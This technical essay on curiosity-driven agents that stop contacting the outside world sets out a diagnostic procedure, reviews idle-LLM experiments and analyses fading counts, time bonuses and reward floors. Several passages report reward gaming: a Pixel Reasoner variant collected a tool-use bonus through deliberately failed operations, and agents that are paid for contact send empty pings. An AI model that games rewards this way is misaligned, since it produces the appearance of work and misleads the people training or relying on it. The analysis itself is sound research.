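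*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) gave speakers an incentive to send different messages in different situations, and gave listeners an incentive to act differently when they received a message than they would have without it. This made it easier for the agents to learn to communicate, and they did better on the task. These incentives remove the reasons for silence in the corridor example, because the speaker gains from reporting even if nobody listens, and the listener gains from paying attention. But neither incentive requires the messages to be true or useful, so the incentive for that has to come from the task reward.

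*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) instead rewards an agent for influencing other agents. The agent estimates what another agent would probably have done if the first had acted or communicated differently, and its reward grows with the difference between that and what the other agent did. In games where agents can harvest apples or clean up a shared river, groups with this reward cooperated better and developed more meaningful communication protocols. One agent moved only when it was pursuing apples, so its movements signalled to a neighbour that there were apples the neighbour couldn't see.

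An intrinsic reward for influencing a listener gives an agent a reason to send messages even if it learns nothing from the replies. This reward may last longer than one for information gain, because the agent can influence a listener again with a message whose effect it already knows. However, the agent can also earn the reward by misleading the listener. A listener with its own task reward has reason to ignore a speaker that misleads it, which would end both the influence and the conversation.

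Agents in these experiments could send messages without penalty, so the results show how hard it is for communication to begin, but not whether it would continue if messages carried a penalty. The experiments also used small simulated worlds and agents that started without any language. Agents built on language models already share a language, so they can interpret an unexpected message much more easily. They still need a reason to send one, so trials with language models that have no task are more direct evidence on withdrawal.

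## Testing an agent for withdrawal

When an agent stops making contact, it may have learned everything worth learning, given up too soon, found something better to do that needs no outside contact, or followed an instruction to keep quiet. An observer can tell these cases apart by changing the agent's surroundings and recording how it responds, but not by counting its messages. The procedure below combines mechanisms from the earlier sections and is not a published standard.

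### The procedure

The agent has to be free to do nothing, which most of the earlier experiments did not allow. The observer also needs to know the contact cost *c*, and should check that the door opens and messages arrive, because a broken door produces the same silence as a withdrawn agent.

1. Log every outward action, with looks and messages in separate columns, because an agent may stop reporting while it still looks.
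2. Measure the information each action brings. For an agent with explicit beliefs, this is its information gain. For a neural network, the observer can measure how far the contact lowers the model's error on a fixed sample of outside observations.
3. Log the intrinsic reward beside these figures, before any rescaling, and separate what the agent earns indoors from what it earns through contact.
4. Keep an independent record of the outside, for example with a camera whose footage the agent never receives.
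5. Once the agent falls silent, change something outside without announcing it, and see whether the agent finds the change.
6. Put the change in plain view, for example by opening a window onto it.

Agents that explore at random need the longest wait before step 5. An agent that looks outside with a probability of 1 percent at each time step has about a 5 percent chance of going 300 time steps without looking, even if it hasn't withdrawn. The chance of going without looking falls to 1 percent at 460 time steps.

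The change must be worth more than *c* by the agent's own measure, and no sound or other trace of it may reach the room. An agent with a visit-count bonus might ignore new books in an old corridor, even in plain view, because they add nothing to its bonus. A newly built room would be a fairer test for that agent.

A completely isolated agent will miss the unannounced change whether or not it was right to stop outside contact. Step 5 therefore tests the agent's isolation, not its judgement. It also shows people who rely on the agent how long a real change could go unnoticed. An agent that does find the change had only paused contact, perhaps because its model expects the outside to change or because it sometimes acts at random.

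Opening the window ends the isolation. If the agent then resumes contact, its beliefs about the outside probably kept it in. If it stays in, the likelier causes are a high contact cost *c*, a better reward indoors or an instruction. The observer can test each of these explanations on a separate copy of the agent, saved on the day it stopped contact, by setting *c* to zero, switching off its indoor activity or deleting the instruction. The observer should also leave one copy unchanged as a control. If the control resumes contact on the same day as the other copies, they weren't responding to the changes.

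### Matching results to causes

The table gives the results expected from each cause, inferred from the mechanisms. More than one cause may affect the same agent.

| Cause | Intrinsic reward indoors | Unannounced change | Change in plain view | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified saturation | About zero | No response, unless the agent rechecks | Contact resumes | The earlier outside record teaches a copy of the agent's model less than *c* per look |
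| Premature stop | About zero | No response, unless the agent rechecks | Contact usually resumes | The same record teaches the copy more than *c* per look |
| Inner substitute | High, and the agent's model keeps improving | No response | Contact resumes only if the outside now offers more | Contact resumes when the observer switches off the indoor source and there is something to learn outside |
| Capture by noise | High, but the agent's model doesn't improve | No response | Little or no response | The same switch, with the same condition |
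| Design that tells the agent to stay quiet | Any level | The agent may find the change but not report it | The agent may look but sends no message | Messages start when the designer removes the instruction |

Both trials give the same results whether the agent stopped because it had nothing left to learn (justified saturation) or stopped too early. Only the independent record of the outside can distinguish the two cases, and it must date from before the change, because afterwards there is something to learn in either case. The observer gives this record to a copy of the agent's model saved on the day the agent stopped, and measures how much the copy learns. The observer should also give the record to a fresh model, in case the copy's beliefs are too rigid to change.

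Rigid beliefs can also keep an agent indoors after the window opens. An agent that is nearly certain that going outside leads to ruin may see the books and still stay in. Setting *c* to zero wouldn't change that, whereas an agent that stayed in only because of *c* would leave at once.

An agent drawn to noise outside the room doesn't go silent, so the observer can detect the problem only through step 2. Inside the room, noise and an inner substitute can be hard to tell apart, and the agent that keeps shuffling cards could belong in either row. The remedy is the same in both cases if the goal is to get the agent to resume outside contact.

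### An invented log

The log below is invented. The agent's reward is its information gain, minus 0.1 bits for each look outside. The door leads to a corridor and a staircase. On day 61, someone silently fills the corridor with books, and on day 91 the observer opens a window onto the corridor.

| Days | Looks per day | Bits per look | Messages per day | Bits per day gained indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
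| 1–10 | 12 | 0.80 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 21–30 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 31–60 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 61–90 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 91–100 | 9 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.2 |

The agent stopped reporting ten days before it stopped looking outside. Its last looks yielded 0.12 bits each, barely more than the penalty for looking, so it stopped at about the time expected from its decision rule. It gained no reward indoors while it was silent, which rules out both an internal substitute for looking outside and a fixation on noise. It failed to notice the books for 30 days but went out once it could see them, so neither an instruction nor a broken door had kept it inside.

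The remaining explanations are justified saturation and a premature stop. Of the agent's first 190 looks, 187 were at the corridor and 3 were at the staircase. A copy of the agent's model, trained on the camera's record from days 31 to 60, learns 0.02 bits per look at the corridor and 0.4 bits per look at the staircase. The agent was therefore right to stop looking at the corridor, but it stopped looking at the staircase too soon. The averages in the log hide this difference between the two places.

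The window corrected only one of these beliefs. Of the 90 looks after day 91, 88 were at the corridor. An observer who saw the agent go back to work might think it had recovered, but it was still neglecting the staircase.

If the agent had gained 6 bits a day indoors during the silence, the zeros in the other columns would instead suggest that it had found something better to do. The observer would then have to check whether the agent's model was getting better at predicting the indoor source.

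### Do idle language models make contact?

In several trials, researchers gave language-model agents no task and recorded what they did. None of these trials followed the full procedure above. Nobody has shown that a curiosity reward drives any of these agents, so researchers can observe behaviour that looks like withdrawal but can't tell from these trials whether it has the same mechanism as in curiosity-driven agents.

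Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. An agent could store notes in memory and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly but didn't start conversations. The agent's last response in each cycle became a private note that opened the next cycle. Szeider gave the agent no task and told it that it was designed for "continuous exploration" and could do what it wanted.

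The number of messages varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 per run and Claude Opus 4.1 sent 7.7, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 5.3, GPT-5 with 2.3, Grok 4 with 2.0 and o3 with 0.7. The o3 average works out to two messages in three runs, so at least one run had none.

The quiet agents kept working. In one run, o3 studied how ants find routes, invented an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad paths, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four bugs. This looks like an internal substitute for outside contact, much like the puzzles that models set themselves in self-play training. But Szeider recorded no intrinsic reward, and the behavior could just as well come from a habit of turning any prompt into a project.

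Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, including every GPT-5 and o3 run, the agent carried out projects. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, including all three Opus 4.1 runs, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own memory instead. For the next cycle, it predicted an internal action.

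Messages also differed in how much information they gave the agent. When one Opus agent linked its own situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the operator challenged the connection and the agent changed direction. Other replies only confirmed a definition. A message count doesn't capture this difference, so the procedure measures information separately.

The trial was too short to show withdrawal, since an agent may not run out of things to do within ten cycles. An average per run also doesn't show whether messages became rarer towards the end. Messages carried no explicit penalty. The agents had no outside world to explore beyond the operator, and none asked for greater capabilities.

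A much longer trial shows how strongly instructions can affect contact. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with access to websites, payment systems and the chat service Discord. The platform's instructions told each agent that it was a personal assistant and should have no independent goals, and by default kept it silent unless someone addressed it. At first, almost all the agents' messages were replies. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The number of messages the agents sent unprompted then rose steeply, and these came to dominate.

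This resembles the last row of the table, in which silence ends when the designer removes an instruction. But Masumori and colleagues changed several things at once and acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate spontaneous behaviour from the effects of the new framing. We therefore can't tell how much of the change came from removing the default of silence.

The measure can also count replies as self-started. A message counted as self-started if nobody had sent one in the previous 15 minutes, so a reply after 16 minutes of quiet would count. In May, the agents began to receive a fixed allowance of $15 a day for their running costs. The total number of messages fell, but the self-started share stayed high. Fewer messages leave longer gaps, so some of the messages in that share may have been replies.

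One episode resembles an unannounced change. An agent called sami published a book of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. The agent discovered the sale about a day later. The test was not clean, because the system included processes that fed the agents information from wallets and online platforms, and sami may not have needed to check for sales itself.

The agents' mass posting to outsiders also drew few replies, and someone dismissed it as "slop". They kept posting, but moved to better-suited platforms and relied more on relationships. An agent rewarded only for information might have made the same switch, but these agents also had a reason to earn money, since an empty budget counted as death.

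### Repetition and silence

Szeider's system could warn an agent when its notes became too similar from cycle to cycle, but it rarely did within ten cycles. Repetition seems more common in longer runs without new input. In *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, a blog post from December 2025, Strix, an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, describes inviting GPT-4o-mini to follow its curiosity and then giving it nothing new for 30 rounds.

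The model kept listing things it could explore without exploring any of them. Strix classified 47 percent of the output as collapsed into repetition. The share was 34 percent when the model also received a text giving it an identity, with values and a purpose.

The difference is weak evidence that an identity helps. The post doesn't give the number of runs or the threshold for collapse, and in a single run of 30 rounds the gap would be about four rounds. In a later experiment, Strix compared 651 lines of memory from a real agent with a four-line invented persona. Both gave a collapse share of about 47 to 49 percent, no better than the original result without an identity. Strix concluded that an identity affects what a model repeats but not whether it repeats.

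The main measure compares the words in consecutive outputs. It misses ideas repeated in new words, as Strix acknowledges. It could also misclassify a model that keeps using the same technical terms while making progress on one problem.

Strix also argues that a model resists repetition better if it sends each piece of text through only some of its internal parts. One such model, with 80 billion parameters in total, had an average similarity of 0.24 between consecutive outputs. A conventional model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.89 and ended up converting hours to minutes and minutes to seconds. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the design caused the difference.

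The post explains the results by comparing a model without input to a closed system running down, and an identity text to the water that keeps a whirlpool turning. But it contradicts itself, describing the repetitive state as low in entropy in one passage and as the state of maximum entropy in another. The analogy also suggests that a steady supply of identity should prevent collapse, but the later experiment didn't find this. In any case, GPT-4o-mini had nobody to contact and had to produce an output every round, so its repetition was not withdrawal.

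Two copies of a model can also repeat themselves while talking to each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the report released with the model, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies with minimal instructions. The copies nearly always began by discussing consciousness and moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes. By the end, many exchanges consisted of symbols, blank space or phrases such as "[Perfect stillness]".

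Each instance still had to take its turn, so this silence was not a decision to end contact. When the instances were able to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with a natural conclusion and without the silent phase. A task didn't always prevent the drift. In automated tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, about 13 percent of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns.

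Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the pattern as a slight bias towards spiritual topics that grows because each instance builds on the other's output. This explanation doesn't require a curiosity reward, so the pattern could occur without one running out.

Conversations between later models ended differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports on 200 similar conversations for each of several models. The spiritual ending appeared in 32 percent of conversations between instances of Opus 4.1, and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Exchanges of single emojis ended 57 percent of conversations with Opus 4.6 and 66 percent with Sonnet 4.6. With Mythos Preview, 55 percent ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. The large differences between related models suggest that training shapes the ending, and that loss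 of novelty alone doesn't determine it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on these conversations in its contents list, and neither does the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

The Mythos Preview card also describes what happens when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". After about seven confused turns, Mythos Preview usually began inventing stories or games, which it elaborated on for 50 to 100 turns. It often urged the user to write something else. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emojis or a "hi". In an earlier informal test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding and then answered "[No response]". Of these cases, this one looks most like a refusal of contact, but it is one anecdote, and the model may have been imitating an irritated person.

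### A direct test with a language model

Szeider's set-up would be a convenient starting point for testing the mechanism itself. It already logs messages, lets the agent manage without contact and prevents the operator from starting conversations. Researchers would need to run it for far more than ten cycles, apply a small penalty to each message, and give the operator news to share only if the agent asks. They would also need two copies of the same model, one trained further with a curiosity reward and the other trained for as long without it.

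If only the curious copy stopped contacting the operator as its intrinsic reward ran out, and it returned when a hint of the news appeared in its room, this would be good evidence that the reward caused the withdrawal. If both copies stopped at the same point, habits from their shared training would be a more likely cause.

The observer has to hide the news from the agent until the right moment, which is difficult online. OpenLife did not conceal its project, and several of its agents discussed it and proposed changes to the system. An agent that knows about a withdrawal test might look outside only because it expects the observer to have hidden something there.

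## Making old things interesting again

If an agent stopped contact too soon, or the outside has changed since, it needs a new reason to look. One way to provide this is to let the agent partly forget what it has seen, so that familiar places become interesting again.

"Novelty decay" is a confusing name for this, because it could mean the decay of the novelty bonus or of the agent's memory of its visits. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes count bonuses that decay with each visit, and this decay ends contact. The remedy is to let the memory of the visits decay, which raises the bonus again. For example, if an agent's count for the corridor fades from 400 to 100, its bonus of 1/√*N* doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

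A designer can also change the weight of the whole bonus. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) suggests learning separate value estimates for task reward and bonuses, so that a new weight takes effect immediately. An operator who knew that the corridor had changed could then double the weight, and an agent that had stopped at 400 visits would make another 1,200. The methods below are for cases in which nobody tells the agent about a change.

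### Counts that fade with time

The corridor agent stopped after 400 visits because its bonus had fallen to the contact cost of 0.05. Suppose the designer multiplies the visit count by a factor *g*, slightly below 1, at every time step, whether or not the agent goes out. Each visit still adds 1. We can work out the agent's long-run visit rate in three steps.

1. The agent goes out when the count is below 400 and stays in when it is above, so the count settles near 400.
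2. At that level, fading removes 400(1 − *g*) from the count at each step.
3. Each visit puts 1 back. The count therefore stays level only if the agent goes out on a share of steps equal to 400(1 − *g*).

The agent goes out on 40 percent of steps when *g* is 0.999 and on 4 percent when *g* is 0.9999. When *g* is 0.99, the count never rises above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bonus never falls below 0.1 and the agent goes out at every step. For other bonuses and costs, the share of steps is (β/*c*)²(1 − *g*), up to a maximum of 1.

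In this worked example, which is not a published result about withdrawal, fading the count rules out a no-contact equilibrium. The count keeps shrinking while the agent stays in, so the bonus eventually exceeds the penalty for going out, even without any news from outside. The count has to fade with time, because if it faded only when the agent went out, it would stop shrinking once the agent stayed in.

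The nearest published result is Garivier and Moulines's (2008) analysis of discounted UCB, a bandit algorithm by Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. Ordinary UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the option with the highest sum of average payoff and a bonus, which is larger for options it has rarely tried. The discounted version multiplies the weight of old tries by a factor γ at each step. The proof shows that, over *T* steps, the agent tries an inferior option whose discounted count is below a threshold *A* at most about 2.7 × *T*(1 − γ)*A* times. With *A* at 400, this is the contact rate derived above, multiplied by 2.7 because the proof gives only an upper limit.

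Discounted UCB fades the payoffs as well as the counts, which matters if the agent's old evidence is misleading. The agent with 150 successes in 500 tries had 200 more failures than successes, so it needed more than 200 successes in a row to return to the refilled library. If its record fades by 1 percent a day, that gap shrinks to about 5 after a year, and then five or six successes are enough.

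Garivier and Moulines also simulated three options over 10,000 steps. The option that was best at the start gave a reward half the time. Another gave a reward 40 percent of the time, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it gave one 90 percent of the time. Ordinary UCB detected the improvement quickly, because it had not yet tried that option often enough for a precise estimate. After the option got worse again, ordinary UCB took a very long time to return to the best one. The discounted version adapted much faster overall. These agents seek rewards and must choose an option at every step, so the result applies to curious agents only by analogy.

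### How fast should the memory fade?

A memory that fades too slowly leaves changes undiscovered, and one that fades too fast sends the agent out for nothing. Suppose the outside changes with probability *q* per step, each step of not knowing about a change loses ℓ, and the agent looks every *m* steps. Looking costs *c*/*m* per step, and the average delay of *m*/2 steps loses *q*ℓ*m*/2 per step. The total is lowest when

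*m* = √(2*c* / (*q*ℓ))

With *c* at 0.05, one change every 10,000 steps and a loss of 0.1 per step, the best interval is 100 steps. In the corridor example, this means setting *g* to 0.999975.

If changes become four times as frequent, the agent should look only twice as often. The rule that Garivier and Moulines give for setting γ has the same square root. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and Υ changes in *T* steps, they recommend

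γ = 1 − ¼√(Υ/*T*)

Every method provably faces a trade-off between trying an option rarely and noticing changes quickly. If an agent rarely tries an option, there is always some change that it will miss for a long time.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) bases the discount factor on the total amount of change expected, not the number of changes, which makes more sense if payoffs drift gradually. The right value also depends on the algorithm. In a fast-changing test, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) used a factor of 0.95 for discounted UCB but 0.40 for its own Bayesian methods. At 0.40, an observation loses about 99 percent of its weight within five steps. All these rules require an estimate of how much the world will change, which the designer of a curious agent may not have.

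A simpler memory counts only recent visits. If the corridor agent counts visits in the last 10,000 steps, it still goes out on 4 percent of steps on average, but it makes 400 visits in a row and then none for 9,600 steps. A burst pipe could go unnoticed for most of that time. Gradual fading spreads the same number of visits evenly, so it seems better for monitoring.

Some language-model training uses a memory of this kind. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), separate "explorer" models earn a bonus for correct answers that differ from earlier ones. One version compared each answer with the 4,096 most recent correct answers and averaged 47.4 percent on five sets of mathematics problems. Another used a running summary of all past correct answers and averaged 48.1 percent. Ordinary training averaged 45.6 percent. The limited memory had no visible advantage, but the two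 versions also measured novelty differently, so the small gap between them may be unrelated to forgetting. Forgetting probably wouldn't help much anyway if the problems don't change.

### A bonus for time away

An agent can also earn a bonus directly for how long it has been away. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, introduced Dyna, a design in which the agent learns a model of its surroundings and practises on it between real steps. The variant Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus to the reward for each action:

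κ√τ

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that place and κ sets the size of the bonus. If κ is 0.01 and contact costs 0.1, the agent goes back out when √τ reaches 10, which is after 100 steps. Because the bonus is part of the practice on the model, the agent can also plan a long route to something it hasn't tried for a while. This should help against detachment, since the bonus at the neglected end of a route keeps growing.

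If the penalty for contact is 0.05, the Dyna-Q+ agent returns every 25 steps, the same rate as with the fading count at *g* = 0.9999. In general, the two methods lead to the same contact rate if κ² = β²(1 − *g*). They differ when something else brings the agent to the corridor. If a task makes it walk through 100 extra times in a row, the fading count rises to nearly 500 and takes more than 2,000 steps to fall back to 400, while with Dyna-Q+ the agent returns 25 steps after its last visit.

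Sutton tested the idea on mazes that change. According to Amin and colleagues, he showed that exploration is essential for efficient learning there, even though it may reduce reward in the short run. In the blocking maze, the agent's usual route closes and another one opens. In the shortcut maze, the usual route stays open while a shorter one appears elsewhere. The shortcut maze is closer to withdrawal, because while an agent in the blocking maze soon finds its route blocked, one that keeps to its old route in the shortcut maze meets nothing that contradicts its model.

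*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reran the blocking maze and found no benefit from the bonus. It ran each agent 30 times for 3,000 steps. Before the maze changed, Dyna-Q+ collected an average reward of 37.4, against 42.2 for the same agent without the bonus. After the change, the two were nearly equal, at 9.6 and 9.8. The survey suggests that the bonus was too small, with κ at 0.0001, or that the test ended too soon. The arithmetic supports the first explanation, since even an action untried for all 3,000 steps would have earned a bonus of only 0.0055.

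A larger κ also makes the agent return sooner to things it was right to avoid, because the bonus has no upper limit and eventually outweighs any fixed penalty. With κ at 0.01, an agent that received a penalty of 10 for falling down a staircase would try the staircase again after a million time steps. This is harmless in a simulated maze, but a second fall could destroy a robot.

### A memory emptied at the start of each episode

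Many training environments are divided into episodes, such as single runs of a game from start to reset. *Never Give Up* (2020), an agent for games with rare rewards, remembers what it has seen in the current episode and empties this memory before the next. The aim is to make it revisit its whole environment again and again. Its intrinsic reward is

*r* = *r*(episode) × min{ max{α, 1}, *L* }

The episodic part, *r*(episode), falls roughly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of similar observations in the current episode. The factor α measures how unusual an observation is compared with everything the agent has seen in its lifetime, using the error from random network distillation. The formula keeps α between 1 and an upper limit *L* of 5.

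The lower limit on α prevents lifelong familiarity from reducing the reward. At a contact cost of 0.05, an agent with this reward would visit even a thoroughly familiar corridor 400 times in each episode. If α could fall to 0.1, the agent would stop after 4 visits. The agent would make 10,000 visits per episode to a corridor new enough for α to reach its upper limit.

The reward can still fall below 1, because only the lifelong factor has a lower limit and the episodic part shrinks within an episode. If the episode never ends, the agent stops going to a familiar corridor after 400 visits, just as it did with an ordinary count.

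An agent that runs a building has no natural episodes, so its designer would have to decide when to empty the memory. If the designer emptied it every 10,000 steps, the agent would look in the same bursts as it would with a memory of recent visits, 400 times in a row and then not at all for 9,600 steps.

The agent might also fail to notice what has changed. *Never Give Up* compares observations using features that favour what the agent can control. If someone else fills the corridor with books, those features may barely change. This is an inference from the design, which was tested in games where the agent causes much of what happens.

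*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared four curiosity bonuses for agents in changing worlds. Two of them, RIDE and NovelD, keep a table of visits for each episode. RIDE divides its bonus by the square root of the episodic count, while NovelD rewards only the first visit to a state in each episode. In a world without resets, NovelD would reward each state once and never again. The other two, ICM and random network distillation, use prediction errors without such a table. All four did about equally well over eight runs each, so the tables gave no visible advantage.

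### A model that expects change

The three methods so far give the agent a reason to return without giving it any reason to think that something has changed. An agent rewarded for information gain can get that reason from its own model, like the agent that looked again on the sixth day. Suppose its corridor now switches between empty and occupied with a probability of 1 percent at each step. After *n* steps, the probability that the agent's last observation is out of date is

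*w* = ½(1 − 0.98ⁿ)

Ten steps after the last look, *w* is about 9 percent. Looking again would remove all the agent's uncertainty about the corridor, so the agent expects to gain information equal to its current entropy, about 0.44 bits. The expected gain is only 0.08 bits one step after the last look, and it rises to 0.90 bits after 50 steps.

The gain from a look never exceeds 1 bit, because the agent can't be more unsure than even odds. If the penalty for looking is more than 1 bit, this agent never goes out again, while Dyna-Q+ would eventually go out however large the penalty. Staying in is a disadvantage if the designer has set the penalty too high, but it helps at the top of the staircase.

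If each look carries a penalty of 0.1 bits, an agent that considers only the next look goes back after two steps, while one that plans ahead waits about six. Waiting longer lets each look resolve more uncertainty for the same penalty. After subtracting the penalty, the agent that plans ahead gains 0.036 bits per step, compared with 0.020 for the other.

In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) took a similar approach in mazes with movable barriers. They derived the bonus from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world and compared the result with Sutton's Dyna. The square root in Sutton's bonus also fits some models of change. If a quantity drifts by small random steps, the typical error of an old measurement grows with the square root of its age. Dyna-Q+ therefore behaves a little like an agent that expects everything to drift at the same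 speed.

A model can be wrong about how fast things change, especially if the agent learns the rate from experience. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform belief about the probability of a switch and sees none in 1,000 steps. It then estimates the probability at about 0.1 percent. If it looks only when it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits of information, it waits about 13 steps before looking again. After 100,000 steps without a switch, it waits about 1,300. Contact never ends completely, but it becomes rarer the longer the corridor stays the same, so the agent would be slow to notice a change after a long stable period. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum for the estimate.

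The model also has to include the right kind of change. For example, an agent that models only people coming and going won't go out to look for books, although it may find some while checking for people.

### Returning to what has changed

Ady and colleagues give the example of a reader who finishes a good book and walks straight back to the bookshop. The reader returns because the shop is likely to have something new, not to buy the same book again. An agent with a fading memory may well return to the shop too, but it would also be content to reread the old book once it had forgotten enough of its earlier readings.

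The table compares where an agent goes under each method. The contact cost is 0.1 bits for the model that expects change and 0.05 bits for the others. The comparison assumes that the model's rates of change are correct and that the agent considers only its next look.

| Method | Corridor that rarely changes (0.01% per step) | Corridor that often changes (1% per step) | Screen of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
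| Fading count, *g* = 0.9999 | Every 25 steps | Every 25 steps | Every 25 steps, if it counts places |
| Time bonus, κ = 0.01 | Every 25 steps | Every 25 steps | Every 25 steps |
| Memory emptied every 10,000 steps | 400 looks, then none until the next emptying | The same, or more if the changes look new | No limit if every image counts as new |
| Model that expects change | About every 130 steps | Every 2 steps | Every step if the agent values knowing the current image, otherwise never |

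Only the model that accounts for change sends the agent more often to the places that change more. With the other methods, the agent can still find a change, but only because it eventually goes everywhere.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example of how badly count bonuses can direct an agent. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours that reveal nothing about the alarm. The agent earns a bonus of 1/√(*N* + 1) for each observation, where *N* is the number of times it has made that observation before. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every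 policy that maximises the total bonus chooses play.

Fading counts would make this preference last longer. With ordinary counts, the average bonus per step eventually falls to zero in both modes, so an agent that cared only about its long-run average would have no preference. With slowly fading counts, the average stays above zero, and by a calculation like the one for the corridor, the agent earns about 1.85 times as much from play as from inspection. The fading would keep the agent active in front of a display it can't learn anything from.

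Viteri and colleagues prove that when an agent is rewarded for information gain, a policy that collects strictly more evidence always earns more total reward. This holds if there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent gives each some prior probability, and it doesn't discount later gains. The result supports combining information gain with a model that expects change, although a designer still has to list the possible changes.

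If that isn't practical, a fading count or a time bonus can bring the agent back, and a reward for learning progress can keep it there. Suppose the fading count sends the agent to the corridor every 25 steps, and someone fills the corridor with books. The count bonus doesn't change, but the agent's predictions fail at first, and it earns the progress reward as they improve. If its progress follows the earlier example, in which the error started at 4 and each visit removed a tenth of what remained, the agent stays for almost 50 visits before it returns to its usual schedule. Until the books arrive, it looks in the corridor 400 times in every 10,000 steps, which lowers its total reward by 20 and teaches it nothing.

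## Reward floors and other standing reasons for contact

A fading memory or a model that predicts change makes an agent resume contact because the outside looks new or uncertain again. A designer can instead give the agent a reason for contact that lasts even when it expects to learn nothing. The simplest such reason is a reward floor, a minimum reward for contact.

### When a floor changes the agent's choice

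Suppose the designer adds a bonus *f* to the agent's reward on every step, whatever the agent does. Staying in is then worth *f*, and going out is worth *r* − *c* + *f*. The bonus cancels out, so the agent still goes out only if *r* > *c*.

If the agent receives *f* only for contact, staying in is worth zero and the agent goes out if

*r* + *f* > *c*

Once the agent has nothing left to learn, *r* is zero and the condition becomes *f* > *c*. With *c* at 0.05, a reward floor of 0.06 keeps the agent going out forever, while a floor of 0.04 doesn't bring it out at all. The floor also has to make up for any indoor reward the agent gives up by going out. The agent with the puzzle machine would need a floor of just over 0.5 while the corridor was new, but more than 4.5 once it had nothing left to learn there.

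Some designs put the lower limit elsewhere in the formula. *Never Give Up* applies it to only one of the two factors in the reward. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) reduces the weight of an information bonus over a series of matches to a set minimum. A minimum weight doesn't prevent saturation, because the bonus is still zero when the information gain is zero.

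### Paying for contact buys empty contact

Suppose the designer adds 0.2 to the reward for each act of contact. A meaningless ping with a penalty of 0.01 then yields a net reward of 0.19. A useful exchange with a penalty of 0.1 yields 0.1 plus its information gain, so the agent prefers the ping unless that gain exceeds 0.09.

Without the reward for contact, the agent would have made the exchange whenever it was worth more than 0.1. The reward therefore adds only useful exchanges worth between 0.09 and 0.1, and otherwise encourages pings. If the agent can send ten pings in the time one exchange takes, the pings earn a net reward of 1.9, and the agent will choose the exchange only if it is worth more than 1.8. The reward then leads the agent to send pings instead of making useful exchanges worth between 0.1 and 1.8, which it would have made without the reward.

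Setting a lower limit on contact rewards is worse than adding a bonus. If the designer raises every contact reward below 0.2 to exactly 0.2, an exchange worth 0.15 earns the same as a ping, but the agent gives up more reward to make it. The agent then prefers the ping unless the exchange is worth more than 0.29.

Pings can still be useful to people because they show that the agent is running, though not that it has looked at anything. They can also end the agent's isolation if the replies sometimes contain news.

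In training, models have both responded to payments for contact and exploited them. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, taught a model to zoom in on images and select video frames while answering questions. Under ordinary training, the share of answers that used these operations fell from about 55 percent to zero within 240 updates. The model was bad at them at first and could answer many questions without them. To prevent this, Su and colleagues gave each answer that used an operation a bonus of

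α × max(*H* − rate, 0)

where the rate is the share of the model's attempts at that question that use an operation, *H* is the minimum they wanted and α sets the size of the bonus. A separate penalty discouraged using too many operations in one answer. The rate fell for 50 updates, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to about 80 percent as the model learned to use the operations well. Scores on four benchmarks were about 2.5 points higher on average than without the bonus.

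Another version of the model, which had not practised recovering from mistakes, exploited the bonus. It ran operations that failed, ignored the error messages and worked out the answer from text alone. These failed operations served the same purpose as the pings.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that the rate reaches the minimum *H*. If using an operation reduces the model's other reward by *d*, using one increases the model's total reward only while α(*H* − rate) is greater than *d*, so the rate should settle near *H* − *d*/α. With hypothetical values of 0.3 for *H*, 0.5 for α and 0.1 for *d*, the rate should settle near 10 percent instead of 30. With the same *H* and α, the rate falls to zero if *d* is above 0.15.

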